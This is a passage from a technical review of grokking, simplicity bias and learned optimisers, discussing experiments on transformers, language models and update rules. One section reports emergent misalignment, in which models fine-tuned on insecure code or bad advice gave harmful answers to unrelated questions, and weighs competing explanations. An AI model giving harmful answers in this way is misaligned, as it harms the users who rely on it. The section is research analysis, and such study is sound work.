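Many of the experiments described earlier used three or five runs per setting, which is too few to measure how often a network generalises. If all three runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 37%, since three successes in a row would then happen about 5% of the time. If none of five runs succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 45% by the same standard.

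A network that has not generalised when a run ends might have done so with more training. A finite run therefore cannot confirm DeMoss and colleagues' description of unregularised networks as staying in the memorising phase indefinitely. Power and colleagues' network trained on division eventually generalised without weight decay.

Leaving out unfinished runs makes delays look shorter. Suppose five runs are limited to 50,000 steps, and three generalise after 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 steps. The average of the successful runs is about 23,000 steps, but the median of all five is 40,000, whatever happens to the other two after the limit. The median is safer than the average of the successful runs when more than half the runs succeed. When fewer do, a study can report only the share that had generalised by each step.

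### Uneven sampling

A delay can also come from differences between the training and test sets. In *Grokking Explained*, Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) built artificial datasets in which each class consisted of several subclasses, each a cloud of points. They removed some or all of the training examples from certain subclasses but still tested on those subclasses. One dataset had four classes with two subclasses each, all equally far apart.

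In one illustration, a training set of 2,000 examples has 416 from each of four subclasses and 84 from each of the other four. The four rarer subclasses make up 17% of the training set, but half of a test set that contains all eight equally. A network can therefore reach a low training loss while doing badly on much of the test set.

When a subclass was missing entirely, test accuracy plateaued. When the researchers restored a small share of its examples without changing the total number of examples, the networks generalised late. With strong enough imbalance, the delay also appeared in training sets of 4,000 and 5,000 examples. In a second dataset, subclasses of the same class were closer together, and networks could generalise late even to subclasses they had never seen. Two-layer transformers behaved much like ordinary networks. The published results are averages over ten runs.

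Carvalho and colleagues conclude that a shift between training and test data is a key factor in delayed generalisation. Their comparisons show that sampling affects whether a network generalises late. But all the networks started with weights eight times the usual size, and *Omnigrok* showed that large initial weights can cause a delay by themselves. Repeating the experiment with ordinary initial weights would show whether uneven sampling is enough to cause the delay. Plotting accuracy separately for each subclass would also help, since an overall average can hide differences in when the network learns each one.

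### Delayed robustness and anti-grokking

Other kinds of performance can keep improving after ordinary test accuracy has levelled off. Humayun and colleagues found that image networks can become robust to adversarial attacks long after they generalise to ordinary images, which they call delayed robustness. Similarly, the linear classifier of Vedantam and colleagues showed a long delay only on examples close to the decision boundary. Those examples lay in such a thin band that an ordinary test set would contain very few of them. Whether a network generalises late can therefore depend on the test set.

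Test accuracy can also fall after it has risen. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked at about one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this "anti-grokking". With a weight decay of 0.01, test accuracy dipped only slightly and then stayed near its peak. The network used squared error, so rounding errors in the softmax cannot explain the collapse.

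Prakash and Martin never changed the training set, so this differs from the ungrokking that Varma and colleagues produced. If Prakash and Martin had stopped training at one million steps, they would have reported an ordinary case of delayed generalisation.

*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, their 2026 extension, reports a similar decline in a transformer trained on modular addition. Its average test accuracy fell from 97% to 68%. This is still far above chance, which is below 1% on this task, although the abstract describes a collapse to chance.

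Prakash and Martin propose two warning signs that need no test data. Both come from WeightWatcher, a tool that Martin developed. One fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ for each weight matrix $W$. According to their theory, an exponent near 2 is ideal and a lower one indicates overfitting. The averages across layers were:

| Task | Before generalising | At best test accuracy | After the decline |
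|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Modular addition | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

On digits the exponent fell below 2 after the decline, but on modular addition it returned almost to its value before the network generalised. Nearly the same exponent can therefore occur with very different test accuracies.

The other sign is what they call a correlation trap, an eigenvalue that is still far larger than expected for random numbers after they shuffle the entries of a weight matrix. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so such an eigenvalue can come from a few extreme weights. On modular addition, the average number of traps per matrix rose from zero at the peak to about five after the decline. The evidence is less consistent on digits, where the 2025 paper lists one trap in each hidden layer at peak accuracy and the 2026 paper lists none. Traps also appeared in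 the network with weight decay, which hardly declined.

### What a study should report

Other researchers can compare a claim about simplicity or delay with their own results only if the study reports:

- the exact formula for simplicity, and whether rescaling the weights can change its value;
- the settings behind it, such as the order of inputs, loss tolerance, compression method or sampler, and whether the conclusion survives changes to them;
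- the accuracy thresholds used, together with full curves of training and test loss and accuracy;
- the number of runs at each setting, including those that did not generalise, and the step at which each one stopped;
- how the training and test sets were sampled, with separate accuracies for any groups that are rarer in training;
- how long training continued after the network generalised, and whether test accuracy held.

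## Observations from language models

A language model usually sees each passage of its training data about once, so its training and test loss fall together, as they do for networks that learn sparse parity from fresh examples. This makes it hard to say when the model has memorised its data, but researchers can still observe what it learns first.

### Short patterns come early

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, studied the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion weights. They took copies saved throughout training and tested how well each predicted two kinds of artificial text. In the first, each token (a word or part of a word) was drawn at random according to how common it is. In the second, each token depended only on the one before it, so "York" would often follow "New", but the sentences made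 no sense. A model that had learned only these short patterns would predict such text well, while a model whose predictions rely on sentences making sense would do worse.

The loss on both kinds of text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again. Belrose and colleagues attribute this second fall to in-context learning, because late in training the largest model predicted the later tokens of an artificial passage better than the earlier ones. In smaller models, the loss rose again towards the end of training.

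This result supports the claim about learning order, where simplicity means how few neighbouring tokens a pattern involves. Short patterns also recur far more often than long ones, so models may learn them first because their signal is stronger, just as a two-layer linear network learns its strong modes first. The result doesn't bear on the claim about the final solution, since the models went on to learn longer patterns.

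### Syntax in masked language models

BERT, a masked language model, predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. Some of its attention heads learn to focus on grammatically related words, such as a noun and its adjective. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, measured how well the strongest attention links matched a grammatical analysis of each sentence. In all three runs, the match improved abruptly between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, while the loss dropped steeply. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a test of picking the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. The jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so an accuracy threshold did not cause them.

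The attention pattern appeared before the grammatical ability, but this doesn't establish that the ability depends on the pattern, because some other change could have produced both. Runs with a stronger pattern were also no better at grammar. Removing the relevant heads from a trained model would not show whether the model needed them to learn grammar, since the rest of the network has adapted to them and might fail without them even if it could have learned grammar another way.

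Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training. They added a term to the usual loss $L_{\text{MLM}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}$$

Here $D(i)$ contains the words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one promotes it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

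| Training | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | Average on language-understanding tasks (GLUE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing the attention pattern removed the abrupt improvement in grammar and lowered the final score to 67%, which is good evidence that the pattern helps models learn grammar. That score is still well above the 50% expected from guessing, so some grammatical ability does not require the pattern. The penalty used to suppress it may also harm the model in other ways, because a word's grammatical partners are often useful for predicting its meaning.

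With the attention pattern suppressed, the loss still dropped suddenly at about step 6,000, apparently because the models had found an alternative strategy. If suppression continued well past this point, the attention pattern never made its usual jump, even after the penalty was removed. Ending suppression during the drop produced the worst models. Ending it at step 3,000 gave a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, although the advantage faded in longer runs.

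Chen and colleagues interpret this as simplicity bias, in which a simple grammatical strategy crowds out a useful alternative. This interpretation is less well supported than the effect on grammar. They consider the attention pattern simple partly because people can interpret it, which is not one of the usual measures of simplicity. They also compare the alternative to treating a sentence as an unordered bag of words, which sounds even simpler. The result is not delayed generalisation either, because the models did not fit a training set long before they improved on new text.

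### Two-step reasoning from invented facts

Researchers can look for a real delay by training a language model repeatedly on a fixed set of facts. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. In ordinary words, two such facts might be "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". Together, these imply the two-step fact that Barack's wife was born in 1964. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and many two-step facts, and tested it on two-step facts left out of training.

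With 7.2 two-step facts for each one-step fact, training accuracy passed 99% after about 14,000 steps, by which point test accuracy had not exceeded 9.2%. Test accuracy became nearly perfect only after about 50 times as many steps, which meets the original definition of grokking.

The delay in generalisation depended on the ratio of two-step facts to single facts. At a ratio of 18, test accuracy reached 96.7% before the model had fitted its training set. Adding entities at a fixed ratio made the training set larger but hardly changed the delay, measured in epochs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than its size.

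They explain this by circuit efficiency, the idea of Varma and colleagues. Before generalising, the model appeared to link each two-step question directly to its answer. Afterwards, its lower layers found the intermediate entity (Michelle) and its upper layers looked up the second fact. A memorising circuit has to store every single fact and every two-step training fact. The generalising circuit needs at most two copies of the single facts, one in the lower layers and one in the upper layers:

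| Two-step facts per single fact | Facts stored by memorising | Facts stored by generalising |
|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | about 314,000 | at most 80,000 |
| 18 | about 724,000 | at most 80,000 |

Adding entities multiplies both totals by the same factor, so the relative advantage stays the same. Stronger weight decay also shortened the delay, as the explanation predicts. However, the number of stored facts is only a proxy for the size of the weights, and it cannot be used to predict how many steps the change will take.

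Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the single facts out of all two-step training examples. The model learned these facts individually but could not combine them, even after two million training steps. Nothing in training pushed the upper layers to store a second copy of these facts, because they never appeared as a second step. The shortest description of the task would be one list of facts and a rule for using it twice, but an ordinary transformer has separate weights in each layer and can't easily use the same list twice. The solution training finds therefore depends on what is simple for the architecture.

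A second task supports this explanation. When the model had to compare two entities, for example by age, it again generalised late, but this time it also succeeded on facts it had seen only in isolation. A comparison needs both facts at once, so the model can look them up in the same layers. Sharing weights between layers also improved two-step reasoning on isolated facts.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, got an ordinary transformer to combine isolated facts by changing only the training data. They showed every fact a second time, with a placeholder that moved it to the position of the second step in a two-step question. Accuracy on combinations of isolated facts then rose to 100% late in training. It stayed low if only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, so the model apparently needed the other facts to connect that format with two-step reasoning.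 The experiment used an artificial world of only 200 entities, but it shows that the earlier failure was not a fixed limit of the architecture.

In at least one transformer architecture, accuracy can rise late without the model learning the intended two-step method. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained transformers that share weights between layers and tried to read the intermediate entity from their middle layers. When the training data included extra two-step examples with the isolated facts in both positions, the models reached the same internal route in about 300,000 steps, instead of about a million. When the extra examples used those facts only as the second step, accuracy still rose late, but the intermediate entity did not appear in the middle layers. Those models also failed to combine new facts with old ones after further training.

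### Questions based on Wikipedia

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, moved this work closer to real data. They used questions based on Wikipedia, which had only about one two-step fact for every two single facts, and no late improvement occurred. They then had a language model write more facts and questions to raise the ratio. The best of three runs gave these accuracies on new questions:

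| Task | New combinations of facts used in training questions | Facts seen only in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two places | 100% | 96% |
| Combining two facts | 93% | 7% |

As with invented facts, the models succeeded at comparison but failed to combine isolated facts. For the comparison task, only 120 of the 1,000 single facts and 60 of the 8,000 questions in the expanded set were original, so the data can only loosely be called real. When Abramov and colleagues used full paragraphs instead of short statements, the models improved much less on isolated facts.

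### The OLMoE study

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in the ordinary training of a language model. They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights that was trained on most of its text about once. Each layer of the model contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

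To decide when OLMoE had memorised a passage, they tracked its average loss per token. If $\ell_i(t)$ is the loss on passage $i$ at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, the passage counts as memorised from the first checkpoint after which the following always holds:

$$\ell_i(t) \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad |\ell_i(t) - \ell_i(T)| \leq \delta$$

They set $\delta$ to 0.05 and chose $\varepsilon$ separately for mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry, so that 20% to 25% of the passages qualified before the last checkpoint. They grouped the passages by the step at which each qualified. They then briefly fine-tuned each copy to follow instructions and grouped benchmark questions by when the answers became correct and stayed correct. Finally, they paired groups of passages with groups of questions that had similar content.

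In the four mathematics pairs that Li and colleagues show, benchmark accuracy rose after the loss on the matching passages had levelled off. The delay was longer for passages that qualified later. They call this "local grokking", and say that the usual form, in which a model memorises most of its data together and later generalises on most of the test, does not occur in pretraining.

Even the local form does not meet the original definition, because the passages were not memorised in the usual sense. In checks on the chemistry data, $\varepsilon$ ranged from 1.5 to 2.0, and a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$ for each correct token. A model that had memorised a passage would assign probabilities close to 1. A passage can also qualify before OLMoE has trained on it, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, and a low loss on unseen text is a form of generalisation.

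The method also guarantees a flat loss curve and a sudden rise in accuracy, because it groups passages by the step at which their loss levelled off and questions by the step at which OLMoE began to answer them correctly. Only the order of the two events is informative. Predicting a web page and answering a benchmark question are different tasks, so there is little reason to expect a model to master both at once.

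The study's measures of routing may be more useful, because they need no test questions. For each passage, Li and colleagues listed the experts that carried 70% of the routing weight in each layer. They then counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one passage's list into another's. After passages had qualified as memorised, those on the same subject took increasingly similar routes. A second measure tracked how smoothly a passage's routing changed from layer to layer. Its published formula gives lower values for smoother routing, although the results treat higher values as smoother, so the sign of its correlations is unclear. The correlations with benchmark accuracy were:

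| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Common sense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between routes | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Smoothness of routing | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

These correlations are less impressive than they look because they cover only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its lasting rise, which number fewer than ten. Several of the published rank correlations are 0.9487 or 0.9747, the values that four or five checkpoints give, respectively, if two tie and the order otherwise matches perfectly. Over so few points, any two quantities that change steadily will be highly correlated. For example, if accuracy at four evenly spaced checkpoints were 30%, 35%, 42% and 50%, its correlation with the number of training steps would be above 0.99. The study does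 not compare its measures with the number of training steps.

One check suggests that the routes reflect more than the passing of time. The distance between mathematics and code passages went up and down without a steady fall, so routes became more similar within subjects but not across the whole model. Researchers do not know whether this causes better benchmark scores, and to find out they would have to change the routing during training, as Chen and colleagues did with attention.

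### Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

The evidence so far concerns what language models learn first and when they generalise. Fine-tuning can test whether training also favours simple final solutions, because a small dataset can leave open how a model should behave everywhere else. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A narrower solution, in which the model writes insecure code and otherwise behaves as before, would fit the same data.

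Soligo and colleagues proposed in 2026 that training finds the broad solution because it is more stable and more efficient, meaning that it reaches the same loss with a smaller change to the weights. Varma and colleagues use "efficient" in a similar sense for circuits. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice under various learning-rate schedules. None of the resulting models behaved much better on other questions at a similar or lower training loss. This fits the proposal, but changing the schedule is a fairly weak way to search for other solutions.

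A linear example shows why a small change might spread. Describe each question by two numbers, the first being 1 if it asks for advice and the second 1 if it concerns medicine. Training on medical questions, $(1, 1)$, has to raise the score for bad advice by 2. The change $(0, 2)$ does this for medical questions only and has size 2. The smallest change that works is $(1, 1)$, with size 1.41, and it also raises the score on other requests for advice, $(1, 0)$, by 1. In general, if training on $x$ must raise the score by $s$, the smallest change raises it on a new question $x'$ by

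$$s\,\frac{x \cdot x'}{\|x\|^2}$$

The effect is therefore strongest on questions that resemble the training data.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data. They measured this distance before fine-tuning, by comparing the model's internal features for each of 822 test prompts with the average for the training prompts. Distance and harmfulness had an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers chose the layer that gave the best correlation in each case, though the relationship held across many layers. The rate of misalignment fell by an average of 52.5% when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, while keeping the content the same.

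Li and colleagues present this as an alternative to the idea that fine-tuning activates a general evil persona. It need not conflict with the efficiency account, since the smallest change in the linear example also spreads to similar inputs. But it counts against the idea that all such datasets share a single broad solution. The internal directions associated with misalignment had a cosine similarity of 0.77 between models trained on bad medical advice and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between models trained on bad medical advice and insecure code.

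The size of the effect is also hard to measure. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but that this was largely due to differences in response length. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues note in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the scoring thresholds. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in quite different ways. Models trained on the same prompts with good answers showed almost no misalignment, so the effect comes from the bad answers. Domingues and colleagues say that the competing explanations have not been tested against each other because each rests on different models, data and training methods.

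Emergent misalignment is therefore suggestive evidence for a simplicity bias in large models, if simplicity means a small change from the pretrained weights. It does not show that broad misbehaviour is simple in itself, because which changes are small depends on what the model learned in pretraining. Similarly, gradient descent in linear regression ends at the perfect fit closest to its starting point, whether or not that fit is simple by any other measure. Many of these experiments also use LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to low-rank changes, and this restriction might itself favour broad solutions.

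A stronger test would alter pretraining so that a narrow change to the model can be smaller, for example by including many texts in which people write insecure code but give good advice. Researchers would then fine-tune the original and altered models on the same insecure code. If efficiency explains the spread, misbehaviour should spread less in the altered models.

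## What the evidence implies for learned optimisers

Gradient descent is an optimiser that people designed. The phrase "learned optimiser" covers three other things, all of which come out of training:

- A learned update rule replaces the formula for gradient descent. It is usually a small network that receives gradients and outputs changes to another network's weights.
- An in-context learner is a trained model that picks up a new task from examples in its input, while its own weights stay fixed.
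- A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that searches for actions or answers that score well on some internal objective.

Learned optimisers involve two levels of learning. Outer training finds a set of weights, and those weights then carry out a procedure that finds its own solutions. A bias in how outer training finds the weights does not determine the bias of that procedure.

The nearest-neighbour method gives a new input the label of the most similar training example. Its program is only a few lines long, so a search for short programs might well find it. But the method memorises every example, including mislabelled ones, and its decision boundary can bend around individual examples. A longer program that fits a straight line and penalises large weights would produce simpler solutions. Researchers therefore have to test a learned optimiser directly to find out what kind of solutions it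 tends to produce.

### How an outer loop trains an update rule

A learned update rule changes a network's weights $\theta$ at each step by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - U(g, \ldots;\, \phi)$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $\phi$ contains the rule's own parameters. In plain gradient descent, $U = \eta g$ and the only parameter is the learning rate. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, used a network with about 1,000 parameters instead. It handles each weight separately and receives the weight's value, its gradient, running averages of past gradients and the step number.

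An outer loop trains the rule:

1. Choose a task, such as training a small image network from random weights.
2. Use the current rule to train that network for many steps. This is the inner training run.
3. Score the result. The score is called the outer loss.
4. Change $\phi$ to lower the outer loss, and repeat with other tasks.

The outer loop fits the update rule to the training tasks. Suppose each task has a single weight $w$ and loss $\frac{1}{2}hw^2$, and the rule's only learned parameter is its learning rate $\phi$. Each inner step multiplies $w$ by $1 - \phi h$. If every task has $h = 1$, the best learning rate is 1, which reaches the minimum in one step. If half of the tasks have $h = 4$ instead, a learning rate of 1 multiplies $w$ by −3 on those tasks, and the runs diverge. For long runs, the best learning rate for this mixture is 0.4, which multiplies $w$ by 0.6 on tasks with $h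 = 1$ and by −0.6 on tasks with $h = 4$.

The fourth step is difficult because a tiny change in the rule can alter a whole training run. Metz and colleagues therefore combined ordinary gradients with evolution strategies, which test slightly different versions of the rule and move towards those that score better.

### Scoring on training loss or validation loss

The outer loss can measure the inner network's performance on its training examples or on held-out validation examples. Metz and colleagues tried both with small convolutional networks on ten-class image tasks. The optimiser trained to minimise training loss reduced that loss quickly but gave a poor test loss. The optimiser trained to minimise validation loss reached a lower test loss than Adam, even though they had tuned Adam's learning-rate schedule and weight penalties.

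A small calculation shows why the choice matters. Suppose that training data give an estimate of a weight equal to its true value plus noise, that both vary across tasks with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the rule can multiply the estimate by a constant $c$. Training loss is lowest at $c = 1$, which keeps the estimate as it is. The expected squared error in the weight is

$$(1-c)^2 + c^2$$

which is lowest at $c = 0.5$, where it is half as large as at $c = 1$. So an outer loop that uses validation loss teaches the rule to shrink weights, and one that uses training loss does not. The amount of shrinking depends on the tasks. If the true weights had variance 9, the best $c$ would be 0.9.

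In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) observed a preference for small weights in a learned optimiser that they had outer-trained on validation loss across about 6,000 tasks. They ran it on the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-y)^2$, which is zero wherever $x = y$. The gradients with respect to $x$ and $y$ are equal and opposite, so gradient descent never changes $x + y$. Starting from $(4, 0)$, it stops at $(2, 2)$. Adam also went to the nearest solution. The learned optimiser moved towards the line of solutions too, but then drifted along it towards $(0, 0)$, as if the loss penalised large weights.

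This is direct evidence that a learned rule can have a different implicit bias from gradient descent, but the bias is towards a small norm, and the test involved only two weights. The result does not show that networks trained with this rule compute simpler functions, because networks with different norms can compute the same function.

*Meta-learning Optimizers for Communication-Efficient Learning* (2023) also used validation loss, for learned rules that train a network across several machines. On one task, two learned rules took about 200 steps to reach a test loss that took conventional optimisers about 600. Rules outer-trained on one task worked well on new architectures with the same dataset but had difficulty with the same architecture on a new dataset, so what a rule learns can be specific to the data it was trained on.

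### VeLO and its successors

The largest attempt to train a general update rule is VeLO (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), which was trained for about four weeks on thousands of Google's AI chips. For each block of weights in the network being trained, a larger network generates a tiny one, which updates the individual weights. VeLO was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 fairly small tasks that the researchers chose, and more than four times as fast on about half of them.

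VeLO's outer loss was the training loss at the end of each run, so it did not directly reward generalisation. VeLO's developers also tried to make a version that users could set to target validation loss, but had trouble training it.

VeLO differs from plain gradient descent in several ways. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that users must specify the number of training steps in advance. The loss then often drops sharply just before the planned end. Step sizes for different blocks of weights can differ by six orders of magnitude. When Metz and colleagues used VeLO on a language model with 100 million weights, many runs diverged because the signals inside the model kept growing. Adding very weak weight decay (0.000001) stabilised them.

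Harrison, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization*, study the "inductive bias" of learned rules, but they mean a bias towards stable training and not towards simple solutions. They analyse a bowl-shaped loss. If the curvature is $h$, an ordinary gradient step of size $\alpha$ combined with a learned step of size $P$ multiplies the distance to the minimum by

$$1 - (\alpha + P)h$$

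With $h = 2$ and a badly learned step of $P = -0.05$, the learned step alone multiplies the distance by 1.1 each time, so the distance grows almost 14,000-fold in 100 steps. Adding an ordinary step of $\alpha = 0.1$ changes the factor to 0.9, and the distance shrinks to almost nothing over the same 100 steps.

Researchers have applied strong weight decay to the parameters of a learned optimiser's update rule, which keeps the learned step small. This penalty is separate from weight decay on the network that the rule trains. A rule with small parameters can still produce a network with large weights, so the two penalties can push towards different kinds of simplicity.

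Harrison and colleagues trained their learned optimiser on only one small image network, in runs of 2,000 steps. It could then train a transformer with 175 times as many weights for five times as many steps, while a similar optimiser without their changes diverged. They used only training loss, and left a bias towards flat minima as an idea for later work.

More recent research has reduced the compute needed for outer training. *Celo* (2025) describes rules that, like VeLO, receive features showing how far training has progressed. *Celo2* (2026) outer-trained a rule on four small image tasks, then used it on ImageNet for 50,000 steps, which was 25 times as long as the runs used in outer training, on a task 30,000 times as large. The rule normalises the size of its updates, and the norm of the network's weights changed during training much as it does with AdamW. This similarity is little help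 in predicting when a network would generalise, since networks can generalise while their norm rises, falls or stays fixed.

### Would networks trained by a learned rule still grok?

These studies measure loss, speed and stability, but not which features a network learns first or how long it takes to generalise after memorising. They therefore don't show whether simplicity bias or delayed generalisation carries over to learned optimisers.

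*NeuralGrok*, the method described earlier that trains a second network to transform gradients, comes closest. But it trains that network in the same run as the main model, to favour updates that generalise, so its results would not show how an update rule trained on other tasks behaves.

In Truong and colleagues' setting, networks trained with AdamW grokked, while those trained with SGD under strong regularisation did not. Their explanation is that an optimiser must be able to reach a memorising solution before it can be slow to leave one. A learned rule that shrinks weights strongly enough might likewise never memorise, and so show no delay.

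Learned optimisers could also change the order of learning. Many normalise gradients, which removes much of the difference in size between strong and weak signals. In the two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns strong modes first because their weights receive larger gradients. If each mode had its own weights and the optimiser normalised every weight's gradient, all modes would grow at the same speed and the weakest would finish first, as with Muon.

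Researchers could test both effects by outer-training two copies of a rule, one on training loss and one on validation loss, and comparing them with SGD and Adam on the linear network and on modular addition. They would need to vary the planned length of the run, because a rule like VeLO behaves differently near the planned end, and an apparent delay in generalisation might only reflect that schedule. They would also need a task where generalisation soon follows memorisation, because VeLO is unreliable beyond about 200,000 steps and the division network of Power and colleagues took about a million to generalise fully.

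The rule that Metz and colleagues built in 2020 receives the validation loss as an input, which gives its inner network some information about the validation examples. A fair test would therefore also need a third set of examples that the rule never uses.

### Learning inside fixed weights

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues investigate whether in-context learners carry out standard learning algorithms by encoding a small model in their activations and updating it as new examples appear in the input. They prove that transformers can do this for linear regression.

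The algorithm a transformer learns depends on its architecture. *One Step of Gradient Descent Is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2024) summarises earlier experiments in which transformers with enough capacity learned ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Transformers with only one layer of simplified attention instead learned to take a single step of gradient descent. Ridge regression was the best possible method for the tasks in those experiments, so the learned algorithm's preference for small weights need not come from a similar preference in the training of the transformer itself.

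The training tasks also determine how smooth the inner solutions are. Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, show that an attention unit can learn to predict by averaging nearby examples, with a window whose width suits its pretraining tasks. For instance, it might weight an example at distance $d$ by $e^{-wd^2}$. If the input contains an example with label 1 at distance 0.1 and another with label 0 at distance 1, the prediction is 0.73 when $w = 1$ and almost exactly 1 when $w = 10$, because the farther example then hardly counts. Outer training could arrive at either value of $w$. The smaller value gives smoother functions and suits tasks whose answers change slowly.

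### When several rules fit the examples

In 2025, Deora and colleagues tested which rule a transformer applies when its input fits both a simple and a complex one. They trained transformers on random sequences in which the next symbol depended on a few or many of the previous ones, and on linear regression tasks of different sizes. The complex rules could always imitate the simple ones, but when a simple rule generated the data, the transformers consistently applied a simple rule.

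A Bayesian calculation explains how such a preference can arise. Compare a fair coin with a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. The second hypothesis can match any mixture of heads and tails, but it has to spread its probability over all of them:

| Result | Probability if the coin is fair | Probability if the bias is unknown | Favoured hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence with 5 heads in 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00036 | Fair, by a factor of 2.7 |
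| One sequence with 50 heads in 100 | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ | $9.8 \times 10^{-32}$ | Fair, by a factor of 8 |
| One sequence with 80 heads in 100 | $7.9 \times 10^{-31}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{-23}$ | Unknown bias, by a factor of about 23 million |

A model that predicts well across a mixture of such tasks has to approximate this calculation, so it will prefer the simpler hypothesis when both fit, whichever optimiser trained it.

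Large language models do not always rely on the simplest feature. In 2023, Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, such as the sentiment of a sentence and its punctuation. The models showed a strong bias towards sentiment, even though checking for a punctuation mark uses fewer inputs and less computation. This bias matches the training data, since people label sentences by sentiment much more often than by punctuation in ordinary text.

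### Prediction as compression

Elmoznino and colleagues argued in 2024 that training a model to predict the next item teaches it to prefer simple explanations of its input. If the model has seen the first $i-1$ examples, its loss on the next label is the number of bits needed to encode that label. Over a whole input of $n$ examples, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 q(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{earlier examples})$$

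where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and a learner guesses until it has found the rule. If it needs five examples, the total is about 5 bits. If it needs 20, the total is about 20 bits. The sum covers both the cost of finding the rule and the errors that remain afterwards, so lowering it rewards explanations that are both compact and accurate. Marty and colleagues used a similar sum to measure how simple a feature is for a network.

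The argument holds, but "compact" here means compact in a code that fits the pretraining data. If one rule governs 15 out of every 16 training sequences and another governs the remaining one, an ideal learner can encode the first in 0.09 bits and the second in 4 bits, even if the common rule takes much longer to write down than the rare one.

### How varied the training tasks are

Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of different regression tasks in pretraining. With few tasks, transformers behaved as if every new task had to be one they had already seen. Above a certain number of tasks, they behaved like ridge regression, which can handle any task.

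To see the difference, suppose pretraining included only two tasks, with slopes 1 and −1, and the new task has slope 0.6. All the examples have $x = 1$, their average label is 0.6, and the noise has variance 0.25. These are the slopes that each method estimates:

| Examples in the input | Choose among known tasks | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

More examples make the first method more confident in the wrong slope, while ridge regression approaches the right one.

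Transformers pretrained on many tasks used ridge regression, even though choosing among the finite set of pretraining tasks would have given a lower loss on those tasks. This is some evidence that outer training has its own bias towards compact weights. Storing 30,000 tasks of eight numbers each takes 240,000 numbers, whereas the formula for ridge regression stays the same size however many tasks there are. But the transformers may instead have had too little capacity or training time to store every task.

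Training time can affect which solution a model learns. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* describes transformers that, when the number of training tasks is intermediate, first behave like ridge regression and later specialise in those tasks. This is the reverse of grokking, in which the specialised solution comes first.

A trade-off between loss and complexity can account for this order. If the specialised solution takes 10,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.01 bits per training example, it becomes worthwhile after a million examples. Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used a Bayesian version of this trade-off to predict when transformers switch from one strategy to the other. The bias towards simplicity delays the specialised solution but does not prevent it, so how long developers train a model can affect how well it learns new tasks from its input.

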